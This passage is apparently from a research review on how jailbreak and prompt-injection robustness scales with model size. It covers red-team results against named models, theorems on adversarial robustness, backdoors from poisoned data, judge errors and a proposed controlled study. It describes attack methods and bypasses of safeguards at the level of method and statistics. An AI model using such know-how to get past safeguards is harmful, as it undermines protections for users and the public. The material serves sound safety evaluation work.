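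Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and other testers spent a total of thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak for cyberattacks, and Anthropic knew of none as of 30 June. By contrast, one expert needed only seven hours to jailbreak the better-defended system in AISI's 2025 comparison, though the two figures concern different subjects. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

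### Successive releases on the same test

Developers' own results are harder to compare. VentureBeat examined safety documents for models available in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic had published prompt-injection results for four kinds of use, some of them with repeated attempts. OpenAI had published a single score for one kind of use, and Google had published no results. Even one company's results become harder to compare over time when it changes its tests.

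The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. As in the studies of repeated jailbreaks, the success rate rose more slowly than it would have if every scenario had been equally hard.

By August 2026, Claude models had done so well on the benchmark made from the 2025 competition that Anthropic stopped using it. TechFeed reports that the replacement, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American AI institutes, has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The earlier success rates against Opus 4.5 can't be compared with rates on the new test.

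The security company 0DIN has instead tried its own catalogue of jailbreaks on successive Claude models. These are the comparisons in which the test stayed the same:

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, one attempt | Opus 4.8: 0.5% | Opus 5: 0.2% |
| Prompt injection, 15 attempts | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% |
| 0DIN jailbreaks that worked | Opus 4.7: 130 | Opus 4.8: 91 |
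| 0DIN jailbreaks that worked | Opus 4.8: 91 | Fable 5: 11 (test cut short) |

The figure for Fable 5 is too low because 0DIN lost access to the model during the test. A catalogue of existing jailbreaks also favours newer models, since their developers have had more time to learn the tricks in it.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. By the reasoning used for the leaderboard's bound, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%.

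Newer models are not always more robust. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 overall but was slightly easier to mislead with a harmful system prompt or a prewritten start to its reply. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, although it did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Franco's attacks also succeeded more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5.

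Gray Swan's tracker applies the same test to the latest OpenAI and Google models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Its rates can be used to compare the two developers, but they don't show whether either improved on its previous model.

### Effort and capability

AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money the developer puts into building and testing them, not on the model's capability. The best evidence comes from comparisons within a single model, which hold capability constant. A jailbreak for biological misuse took about 30 times as long to find as one for other harmful requests to the same model. Grok 4.5's safeguards improved only in biology, which targeted work also explains better than a general gain in ability does.

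Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but the company gave Mythos 5 fewer safeguards because only trusted organisations could use it. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. When Amazon reported its bypass, Anthropic blocked it within weeks by training a new filter, without needing a more capable model.

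This evidence shows that effort spent on safeguards can make a large difference, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from capability. AISI published a measure of capability but none of effort. Developers with the most money tend to build both the most capable models and the most elaborate safeguards, so the slight positive trend with GPQA score could be due to effort. But a more capable model may also benefit more from the same safety training. A direct test would put identical safeguards around a weaker and a stronger commercial model, which none of these studies did.

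These results therefore give little support to the forecast that human attackers will become less successful as models overtake them in ability. Davies said that the institute's team came up with more sophisticated attacks whenever developers made progress. The experts of 2025 were probably better at finding jailbreaks than those of 2024, so expert hours may understate how much safeguards have improved.

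If robustness depends mainly on effort, a model that matches today's leaders in capability a year or two from now won't necessarily be as well protected. AISI notes that the cost of building a model of a given capability has fallen quickly, which makes it hard to ensure that every developer who reaches that level also invests in safeguards. Strong protection on the leading models can still delay misuse and give others time to prepare.

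## Theoretical predictions about size and robustness

A theorem can cover models of every size that satisfy its assumptions, including models that don't yet exist and so can't be tested in experiments. The theorems that make predictions about scale concern parameter counts, training data and prompt length. Two less formal arguments concern what a model understands and how the contest between attackers and defenders changes when both invest more.

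### Parameters needed for a smooth fit

Small changes to an input can't fool a model whose output changes slowly. The Lipschitz constant L measures this: moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L × r. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model that fits its training data very closely must have an L of at least roughly

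√(nd / p)

where n is the number of training examples, d the number of dimensions of each input and p the number of parameters. About n parameters are enough to fit n points somehow, but fitting them smoothly, with L near 1, takes about nd.

The proof has three main assumptions. The first is that the labels contain random noise and the model fits them closely enough to have partly memorised the noise. The second is that the parameter values are not extremely large. The third is that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them, as it does on points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere.

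Suppose the labels are random, either +1 or −1. A smooth function stays close to its average on most inputs, so it can rarely reach both values. The chance that one such function fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about

e^(p − nd/L²)

This is practically zero unless L² is at least about nd/p.

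As an example, Bubeck and Sellke took a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, but real digits fill only a small part of the space of possible images, so they guessed an effective dimension of 15 to 150. Without constants, the formula gives these lower limits on L:

| Parameters | Effective dimension 15 | Effective dimension 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 3.9 | 12 |
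| 1 million | 0.9 | 3 |
| 10 million | 0.3 | 0.9 |

A smooth fit should therefore need about 1 to 10 million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy on digits jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The prediction is rough, but it is closer to these results than the old rule of one parameter per example.

For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 100 million to a billion. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small. But the 10 to 100 billion figure assumes all 14 million images in the full collection and an effective dimension of roughly 700 to 7,000. The usual training set has 1.28 million images, and one estimate they cite puts the effective dimension at about 40. Those numbers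 give about 50 million parameters, fewer than the robust networks already had.

*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) calculates the law's constants explicitly, without optimising them. With these constants, the proven limit is at least 500 times lower than √(nd/p) for typical data, and below 0.03 for every entry in the table. The law is therefore better evidence of how the limit changes with size than of how many parameters a particular task needs.

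### Why enough parameters may not be enough

The law gives a minimum size for a smooth fit, but a model above that size can still be fragile, depending on the kind of model. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) analyzes random-features models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random starting values. Under the paper's assumptions, such a model's sensitivity to small input changes grows at least as fast as the sixth root of the number of training examples, however many parameters it has. Another simplified network, the neural tangent kernel model, becomes robust once p exceeds nd if it uses a suitable symmetric activation function.

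The law also does not apply if a developer stops training before the model fits the noise. Distilling a large robust network into a small one improves the limit by at most a logarithmic factor, so it does not avoid the law.

Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. The original conjecture concerned two-layer networks with weights of any size, and Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved it up to one logarithmic factor for a broad class of networks. The restriction on weights can't be dropped for all networks, because Bubeck and Sellke built three-layer networks with unlimited weights that violate the law. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption about the inputs, but their limit is only about √(n/p). It lacks the factor d, so it doesn't guarantee that a smooth fit needs many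 more parameters than an ordinary one.

Bubeck and Sellke also left open how smoothness relates to accuracy on attacked test data, which is what researchers measure in experiments. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connected the two, but its bounds don't involve the number of parameters, so they can't be used to predict the effect of model size.

The theory applies less directly to language models than to image classifiers, because self-attention, the central operation in most language models, generally has no finite Lipschitz constant. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring the average distance from an input to the nearest one that the model labels differently. It again finds that a robust close fit needs about nd parameters. But the average distance can be large even if some inputs lie very close to a decision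 boundary, and an attacker can choose those inputs.

It is also unclear whether language models fit their training data closely enough for the law to apply. Von Berg and colleagues think the models can. But the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on nearly 1,300 tokens per parameter. If each predicted token counts as an example, the model has far too few parameters to memorise much of the noise, and the law sets no useful limit. The law may be more relevant to safety training, which uses much less data, but the effective dimension of a prompt is unknown.

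### More data for robust learning

A larger model may also fail to become robust because its training data contains too little information. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple two-class problem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Each input has d values. In one class, every value is shifted from zero in a fixed pattern, and in the other the shifts are reversed. Random noise that grows with the fourth root of d partly hides the pattern.

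One labelled example is enough to learn to classify ordinary inputs with at most 1% error. If an attacker may change each value in an input by up to ε, the number of examples needed grows roughly as ε²√d, where d is the number of values in the input. This holds for every learning algorithm and every size of model. The attacker doesn't need to know the classifier, because the proof applies the same change to every input in a class.

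Suppose each input has 10,000 values, each with a shift of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A simple classifier stores one training example and scores new inputs by how well they match it. The correct class scores about 10,000, give or take 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. But the stored example is mostly noise, and its values average about 4 in size. An attacker who changes each input value by 0.5 in the most harmful direction can therefore lower the score by about 20,000 and reverse the answer. If the classifier instead stores the average of 25 examples, most of the noise is removed, and the same attack lowers the score by only about 5,800, which is too little to reverse the answer.

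On a fixed dataset, extra parameters may not make a model more robust. If developers collect more data as they enlarge a model, robustness can improve, but much of the improvement may come from the data. Schmidt and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network learned to classify attacked training images from CIFAR-10 but got only 47% of attacked test images right.

The gap depends on the type of data. When Schmidt and colleagues used values that were only +1 or −1, simple linear classifiers again needed much more data to become robust. A classifier that first rounded each value to +1 or −1 didn't need the extra data, because rounding removed the attacker's small changes. The right design can therefore provide robustness that extra size can't. The theorem covers only small changes to each of many numbers, so it doesn't apply to rewording a prompt.

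Some of the extra data can be unlabelled, as in Carmon and colleagues' experiments. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, separated robust error into a part that depends on correct labels and a part that depends only on whether the model gives the same answer before and after an input is changed. Unlabelled examples can reduce the second part. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases in which more data makes adversarially trained models less accurate on unaltered inputs.

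### Prompts that bring out hidden behaviour

For language models, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a result about prompt length. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, and α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. Safety training can make α tiny. But each sentence typical of the bad part shifts the weights towards it, much as evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses. If β measures how well the two parts are separated, each such sentence multiplies the odds of the bad part by at least about e^β. There is then a prompt that makes the model behave almost as badly as its bad part, to within a margin ε, with a length of

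(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] sentences

Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for models in the Llama family. With a margin of 0.01, the formula gives:

| Starting weight of the bad part | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 66 million | 4.8 sentences | 1.2 sentences |
| 1 in 11 trillion | 7.2 sentences | 1.8 sentences |

Making the bad part far rarer adds only a few sentences to the attack prompt, because the prompt's length depends on the logarithm of α. Better separation has a much larger effect, and it shortens the attack prompt. Showing the best of several sampled replies helps the defender little: with 16 replies and a β of 5, the attack needs about half a sentence more. Placing a protective prompt before the attacker's text helps more, because the attack must grow in proportion to the protective prompt's length.

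Model size could affect both α and β, although it doesn't appear in the formula. Better safety training in a larger model might lower α, but a sharper distinction between good and bad behaviour would raise β and shorten the attack. Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times higher in a safety-trained Llama 2 model than in its pretrained version. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with the right prompt.

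The researchers tested the theory on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Nobody can extract the bad part from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its sentences as the prompt. The original model's behaviour turned bad after about three sentences, close to what the fitted values of α and β predicted. But the tests covered only agreeableness and attitudes to immigration, and the fine-tuned copy may not resemble anything inside the original model.

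Many-shot attacks fit the theory only partly. In Anil and colleagues' tests, safety training only delayed these attacks, as if it had lowered α but not β. However, their success grew gradually over hundreds of examples rather than abruptly after a few sentences. Another version of Wolf and colleagues' theorem, in which the separation fades as the prompt grows, may describe these attacks better.

The theorem's most important assumption is that the bad part of the model stays bad after every possible prompt. A small chance of a harmful reply to an ordinary request doesn't establish that such a part exists. A model that reliably refused after every prompt would not contain one, so the theorem doesn't rule out such a model. It also covers only the model itself, not separate filters.

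*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) gives a different impossibility proof. It treats a network as an analytic function, a very smooth function whose values in any small part of a connected region determine its values throughout that region. So if a developer requires one function on harmful inputs and a different one on harmless inputs, a single network can't match both exactly. This holds at any size, but a larger network might still come close enough to both for practical purposes.

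### Understanding the attacker's intent

A jailbreak often disguises what the user wants, so a model that understands people better should be harder to mislead. Panfilov and colleagues say that better reasoning about intent is one reason to expect stronger resistance. They cite *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress, as foreseeing systems that nobody can jailbreak, but note that it offers no empirical evidence for this. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

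Good understanding on average doesn't limit how badly a model can fail in the worst case. A model could interpret nearly every request correctly and still misjudge the few that an attacker searches for. Schmidt and colleagues likewise point out that a classifier can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still be fooled by rare ones. KataGo's losses to the cyclic attack are an example. Better understanding may make failures rarer and slower to find, but nothing in the argument implies that it would eliminate them.

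Some requests also contain no sign of bad intent. An honest programmer and a criminal could send the same code with the same request to fix its flaws. To treat them differently, the model would need information about the users that it can't get from the request, however well it reads it.

Experiments don't show a steady benefit from capability either. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested prompt injections on five sizes of Qwen2.5. Among the models that did their normal task with at least 90% accuracy, attack success rose to 47.0% at 7 billion parameters and then fell to 42.5% at 14 billion. The largest model ran in compressed form, so that small improvement is hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B did the normal task equally well, yet attacks on it succeeded only 27.1% of the time.

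### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, study how a contest changes when attacker and defender both invest more. They write the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. They then calculate the ratio of D to the smallest A that gives the attacker a chosen level of success. Scaling favours the attacker if this ratio rises as D grows, and the defender if it falls.

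In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, rising spending favours the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling. The attacker gets better at finding gaps in the defence until spending is high enough for the defender to cover nearly everything. For example, a wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because attackers can go round it.

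A simple calculation shows how this could work for software flaws. Suppose each side independently finds the same share q of all flaws, and the defender fixes those it finds. The attacker can then use a share q(1 − q), the flaws that it found and the defender missed:

| Share found by each side | Usable flaws out of 100 | Chance of at least one | Usable flaws out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% | 99 |
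| 50% | 25 | nearly 100% | 2,500 |
| 90% | 9 | nearly 100% | 900 |
| 99% | 1 | 63% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% | 10 |

The number of usable flaws starts to fall once the attacker and the defender each find more than half of all flaws. But an attacker who needs only one still has a good chance of success until the defender has found almost all flaws. The more flaws there are, the larger the share the defender must find before that chance drops.

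Language models may have a very large number of flaws, and that number may grow with capability, as with encoded requests. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) argues that if one prompt can break a system, infinitely many can, because an attacker can always add harmless text and tell the model to ignore it. That rules out blocking prompts one at a time. But many of these prompts are nearly identical, and one defence might stop them all, so the number of distinct weaknesses matters more than the number of prompts.

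Garfinkel and Dafoe don't expect OD-scaling in every contest. They think missile defence is unlikely to meet the conditions for it, while defence against drone swarms might. In the log-log plots of Howe and colleagues, OD-scaling would appear as a line whose slope starts below 1 and later rises above 1. The actual lines were roughly straight, with slopes below 1. Either the defenders had not yet used enough compute to cover most weaknesses, or adversarial training against one attack never covers most of them.

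## Why the studies disagree and how far their trends can be extended

Theory makes few firm predictions about current models, so we have to rely mainly on experiments, and their results conflict. The table lists the ten bodies of evidence by what the researchers varied and how they measured it.

| Case | What was scaled | Defence | Attacker's access and budget | Measure | Direction found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
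| Image classifiers | Parameters, data, compute | Adversarial training | White-box, up to 2,000 steps | Robust accuracy | Slowly harder to attack; almost no gain without the defence |
| Pythia and Qwen2.5 | Parameters | None, then adversarial training | Mostly GCG, varied iterations | Share of correct examples broken | Uneven without a defence; with one, fewer examples needed but more compute |
| Computing cost of jailbreaks | Parameters | Safety training | White-box and black-box, ten queries | FLOPs to 50% success | More compute, mostly because the target takes more to run |
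| Models attacking models | Capability of both sides | Safety training that varies by developer | Black-box, about 25 tries | Best success rate | Harder once the target overtakes the attacker; unclear within families |
| Attacks that need a capable target | Parameters, capability | Safety training | Black-box, often one long or encoded prompt | Success rate | Often easier |
| Longer reasoning | Reasoning tokens | Safety training or a rule in the prompt | Mostly black-box, up to 25 tries | Success rate | Harder where the rule is clear; mixed elsewhere |
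| Transferred attacks | Target size and family | Safety training | White-box on a surrogate, few tries on the target | Share that transfer | Slightly harder with size; much harder across families for GCG |
| Poisoned data | Parameters and clean text | None, then later training | A fixed number of documents | Strength of the backdoor | No harder, sometimes easier |
| Go programs | Search, training, network size | None, then three defences | Unlimited games against a frozen copy | Win rate | Slowly harder with search; training did not remove the weakness |
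| Frontier chatbots | Release date, capability | Safety training and filters | Black-box, hours or dollars | Effort per jailbreak | Much harder for some developers; weak link to capability |

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must validly measure its quantity. Few pairs of rows in the table meet the first condition, but comparing more similar rows removes some of the conflicts. For example, the image and text results largely agree when the defence is the same. In both, size alone gives little reliable protection, but larger models usually end up more robust when they are trained against attacks.

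Other conflicts would remain even if all the studies used the same budget and measure, because the attacks work in different ways. Encoded requests and many-shot prompts exploit the target model's own skills, and poisoned documents affect a model before any safety training.

### Three studies of one model family

Several groups have tested the Qwen2.5 models, which makes it easier to see what else differs between studies. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, sent each of twelve models 400 harmful requests, first plain and then inside published jailbreak templates. The table compares the template results with those of two earlier studies. The figures for Panfilov and colleagues come from their fitted lines, with Qwen2.5 72B as the attacker.

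| Study | Attack | Tries per request | 0.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal | Published templates | 1 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 12.6% |
| *Risk Under Pressure* | Random choice of template | up to 10 | 99% | 94% | not tested |
| Panfilov and colleagues | Best of four language-model attacks | about 25 | 97% | 99% | 94% |

The number of tries could explain most of the difference between the top row, where size seems to give strong protection, and the bottom row, where it seems to give almost none. If every request had a 12.6% chance of working on the largest model and the tries were independent, ten tries would break 74% of requests and 25 would break 97%. Success would rise more slowly than this because real requests vary in difficulty, but most of Panfilov and colleagues' attacks improved their prompts between tries, which would make it rise faster.

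Differences in the number of tries do not explain every result. *JailBound* found that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was easier to attack than the smaller and larger Qwen2.5 models it tested. Vulnerability also peaked at 9 billion parameters in Qwen3.5 and 12 billion in Gemma. Mid-sized models may understand an attack without being good at refusing it, but each peak could also reflect one unusually fragile model.

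Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much chance affects a model's resistance to jailbreaks. They took billion-parameter models from three pretraining runs on each of 25 data mixtures and gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. The data mixture accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. Among pairs of models from different pretraining runs on the same data, only 27% had the same most effective attack template out of the 91 tested. Most scaling studies have just one pretraining run at each size.

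### Differences in training and set-up

Developers may give their larger models more safety training, and companies differ greatly in how much they give models of any size. In Pal's tests, templates succeeded on 25.4% of requests to Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and on 53.8% of requests to a Llama model of about the same size. They succeeded on 41.0% of requests to Mixtral, which has 47 billion parameters. Panfilov and colleagues suggest measuring the compute spent on safety training, but developers rarely disclose it.

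Researchers may also run small and large models differently. Pal compressed the models below 8 billion parameters to 4 bits per parameter and ran them on a free cloud GPU, but used hosted services for the larger ones. The biggest drop in the Qwen2.5 results, between 7 and 72 billion parameters, coincides with this switch. According to earlier work that Pal cites, such compression usually has a mild effect on refusals, but Pal did not run any model both ways to check.

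### Answers too poor to be harmful

A weak model often neither refuses nor helps. Under Pal's templates, 31.1% of replies from the smallest Qwen2.5 model were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer, compared with 12.3% at 7 billion parameters and 1.4% at 72 billion. Small models look too fragile if a judge counts these replies as successful attacks, and too safe if it counts them as failed ones.

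As a stress test, Pal subtracted all the muddled replies from the successes. The three Qwen2.5 rates then become 39.7%, 38.9% and 11.2%, so the difference between the two smaller models almost disappears. The test makes the extreme assumption that the judge counted every muddled reply as a success, which it probably didn't, but it shows how much of an apparent size effect can come from incompetence.

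Counting only requests that a model refused before the attack, as Howe and colleagues did, helps with this but leaves a different set of requests for each model. Their smallest chat model refused far fewer requests than their largest, and the ones it did refuse were presumably the most obviously harmful. A fairer comparison would use only the requests that every model refused.

### Fixed budgets and saturated success rates

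Success rates measured at a fixed budget can miss differences in how much compute an attack needs. In *Risk Under Pressure*, for example, PAIR succeeded on nearly every request against both the smallest and the largest Qwen2.5 model but needed more compute for the larger one.

Differences also shrink as success rates approach 0% or 100%. To avoid both extremes, Howe and colleagues ran GCG for ten iterations on three of their tasks and two iterations on the other three. Another remedy is to compare odds. Pal's templates raised the success rate by 59.0 percentage points on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, from 11.8% to 70.8%, and by 10.8 points on the largest, from 1.8% to 12.6%. But they multiplied the odds of success by 18 on the smallest model and by 8 on the largest, so the effects were closer in odds than in percentage points.

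When attacks rarely succeed, a few misjudged replies can change the odds substantially, since 1.8% of 400 requests is only about seven replies. Pal calculated that if the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies and missed 10% of harmful ones, correcting for these errors would almost remove the remaining difference in odds between small and large models.

### Errors by automatic judges

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automatic judges with human labels on 596 replies. A purpose-built classifier found 97.4% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of those it flagged were not harmful. Three chat models used as judges wrongly flagged about as many replies or fewer, but found only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. If half of a set of replies were harmful and the judges made errors like these, the reported attack success rate could range from about 3% to 58%, depending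 on the judge.

A human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automated judges did no better than chance on average when scoring replies to attacks. In Chang and colleagues' study, models failed to refuse 52.8% of the time according to the judge's labels, but a human audit lowered this to 27.8%.

An error that affected every model equally would change the success rates but usually not their order. An error that varies with model size is a greater danger. Pal found that the judge agreed less with a human checker on the models that broke most often (correlation −0.96), which were mostly the small ones.

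### Leaked test questions and separate filters

Researchers publish their attack prompts, and developers train models on them. Chang and colleagues found that some of their benchmark prompts also appeared in their safety training data, and removed them. Outsiders can't check for this overlap when a model's training data is secret. A newer model may therefore refuse a well-known prompt because it was trained on it, which would make newer and better-funded models look more robust against new attacks than they are.

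Filters cause a similar problem. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) points out that research largely overlooks them, and argues that an attack should count as successful only if it also gets past them. That is the right test for a product, but it doesn't measure the model itself. The most capable targets in Panfilov and colleagues' curve were all closed models, so filters may account for some of the robustness that seems to come from capability.

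### What seven models can show

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tried 250 attack prompts on each of seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The attacks tended to succeed less often on larger models, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but the p-value was 0.12. They conclude that size does not predict robustness.

The data can't support that conclusion. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the usual threshold. An approximate 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from −0.94 to +0.2, so the result is compatible with strong protection from size, no effect or slight harm. The same correlation across eleven models would have been significant.

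The direction of the trend also depends on what counts as harmful. Niloy and Rahaman's main measure included replies with some harmful content and heavy caveats. Counting only replies labelled fully harmful changes the correlation across the same seven models to about +0.3. A simpler judge, which looked for standard refusal phrases, put Llama 3.1 8B at 40.8% and the older Llama 3 8B at 16.8%, while the main judge put them at 18.4% and 17.2%. The simpler judge had missed refusals written with curly apostrophes, among other faults.

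### Weak attacks make defences look strong

Even a large and carefully judged study can mislead if its attacks are weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with more than 500 people. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

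Attacks from a fixed set succeeded 2% of the time against a model trained to resist prompt injection, but an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Adaptive attacks got past three filters more than 90% of the time and a fourth 71% of the time. On a selected subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors had a combined success rate of 100%.

Much of the evidence on size comes from fixed prompts or general attacks not adapted to the target. If larger models have learned to resist familiar attacks more thoroughly, robustness will appear to rise with size in these tests even if a tailored attack would break every model. Nasr and colleagues did not vary model size, so their results don't show how often this happens. They also gave their attackers generous resources and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. Some of the defences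 may have increased the resources an attack requires, which is what matters when comparing the resources attackers and defenders need.

### A study that would isolate size

A decisive experiment would change the number of parameters and as little else as possible:

1. Pretrain one family at five or more sizes on the same data, with at least three runs at each size.
2. Give every model the same safety training, and keep a copy of each without it.
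3. Write new harmful requests after training has finished, and keep those that every safety-trained model refuses when asked plainly.
4. Attack each model separately, without filters, using gradient search, language models and human experts who adapt to it.
5. Record success after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries, along with the compute, money or working hours per success. Report the number of tries separately from the compute needed to run the target.
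6. Have people check a sample of replies from every size.

"The same safety training" is ambiguous because larger models learn more from each example. It could mean giving every model size the same examples or the same compute. The study would need both versions, since the first shows what a developer gains from size when data is scarce and the second shows the gain when compute is scarce.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) already follows part of this design. It sends each request to a model in plain form and again inside an attack, under the same conditions. It also uses human labels to calibrate its automatic judges.

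Chang and colleagues came closest to holding training constant. They gave the same safety training to models of 150 million, 300 million and a billion parameters, all pretrained on the same mixture of data. The average rate at which the models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts fell with size, from about 78% to 70% to 49%. This is some of the cleanest evidence that safety training works better on larger models. But the prompts were fixed, the judge missed many refusals, and all three models were tiny by current standards.

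Larger versions would take a lot of computing time. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours on an A100 chip, so three runs would take 45,000 hours. Even with three runs, small effects would be hard to detect. At a billion parameters, the average of three runs had a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If other sizes are similar, a difference of less than about 5.5 points between two sizes could easily be chance.

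### The distance to frontier scale

Nobody has run such a study on the largest models, so any claim about them has to extend a trend from smaller ones. Developers seldom publish the compute used to train their leading models. The table assumes 10²⁷ FLOPs as a round figure, and estimates each study's largest model at six operations per parameter per token:

| Trend | Largest model | Training compute | Powers of ten below 10²⁷ | Powers of ten covered by the data |
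|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 13B | 2 × 10²² | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Attack and defence compute, Howe and colleagues | Pythia, 11.6B | 2 × 10²² | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Compute per jailbreak, *Risk Under Pressure* | Qwen2.5, 7B | 8 × 10²³ | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Template success, Pal | Qwen2.5, 72B | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 | 2.2 |

If the true figure for frontier models is ten times higher, every distance in the table grows by one order of magnitude. Only Pal's data cover a range as wide as the distance over which they would have to be extrapolated. The other trends don't fit this table. The capability-gap curve uses exam scores, and the Go and reasoning results use search or tokens. The tests of frontier chatbots need no extrapolation, but they include too few comparable models to establish a trend.

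On a log-log plot, an error of e in the slope multiplies a forecast by 10^(e × d), where d is the distance in powers of ten. Over 4.7 powers of ten, an error of 0.1 changes the forecast by a factor of 3, and an error of 0.3 changes it by a factor of 26. A much smaller error reverses the forecast of whether attack or defence gains if it moves the combined exponent across 1.

The jailbreak results in *Risk Under Pressure* show how easily this happens. The study has three Qwen2.5 sizes, so the slope can come from the two smaller models or the two larger ones. The table extends each slope from 7 billion to a trillion parameters, which is only 2.2 powers of ten:

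| Attack | Slope, 0.5B to 3B | Slope, 3B to 7B | Forecast from the smaller pair | Forecast from the larger pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.27 | 0.63 | 89 TFLOPs | 510 TFLOPs |
| PAIR | 0.44 | 0.16 | 340 TFLOPs | 87 TFLOPs |

The forecasts differ by factors of about six and four, and they also differ on which attack would need less compute. Most are impossibly low, because a trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token needs about 500 TFLOPs to write a single 250-token reply. The slopes are too flat because the judge uses a fixed amount of compute, which makes up most of the total for small targets but a shrinking share for larger ones. A forecast that modelled the judge, the target and the number of tries separately would avoid this mistake, but it would still depend on how the number of tries changes with target size.

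Extending a trend to more tries has its own limit, the size of the prompt set, as Biroli found.

### The forecast for human attackers a year later

Panfilov and colleagues forecast in 2025 that human attackers will become less effective, and 2026 tests by Timm and colleagues allow a rough check. Of one expert's 500 fixed attacks, which were not tuned to any particular model, hundreds were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none were on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

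Solving the forecast formula for capability gives the highest MMLU-Pro exam score at which a person could still break 75% of requests, the threshold for a universal jailbreak in those tests. If the formula's ambiguous −0.79 is the intercept b, that score is about 0.75. A flagship model of 2026 almost certainly scores higher, so this reading of the forecast looks wrong. If −0.79 is instead the capability gap at which half of requests break, the limit is about 0.91, and the results for Grok and Gemini could still fit. The comparison is loose because those tests used different requests from the ones behind the forecast.

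The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol go in the predicted direction, but stronger filters and more work on safeguards would produce the same pattern. Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, and Amazon had reported a narrower bypass of Fable 5 a month earlier.

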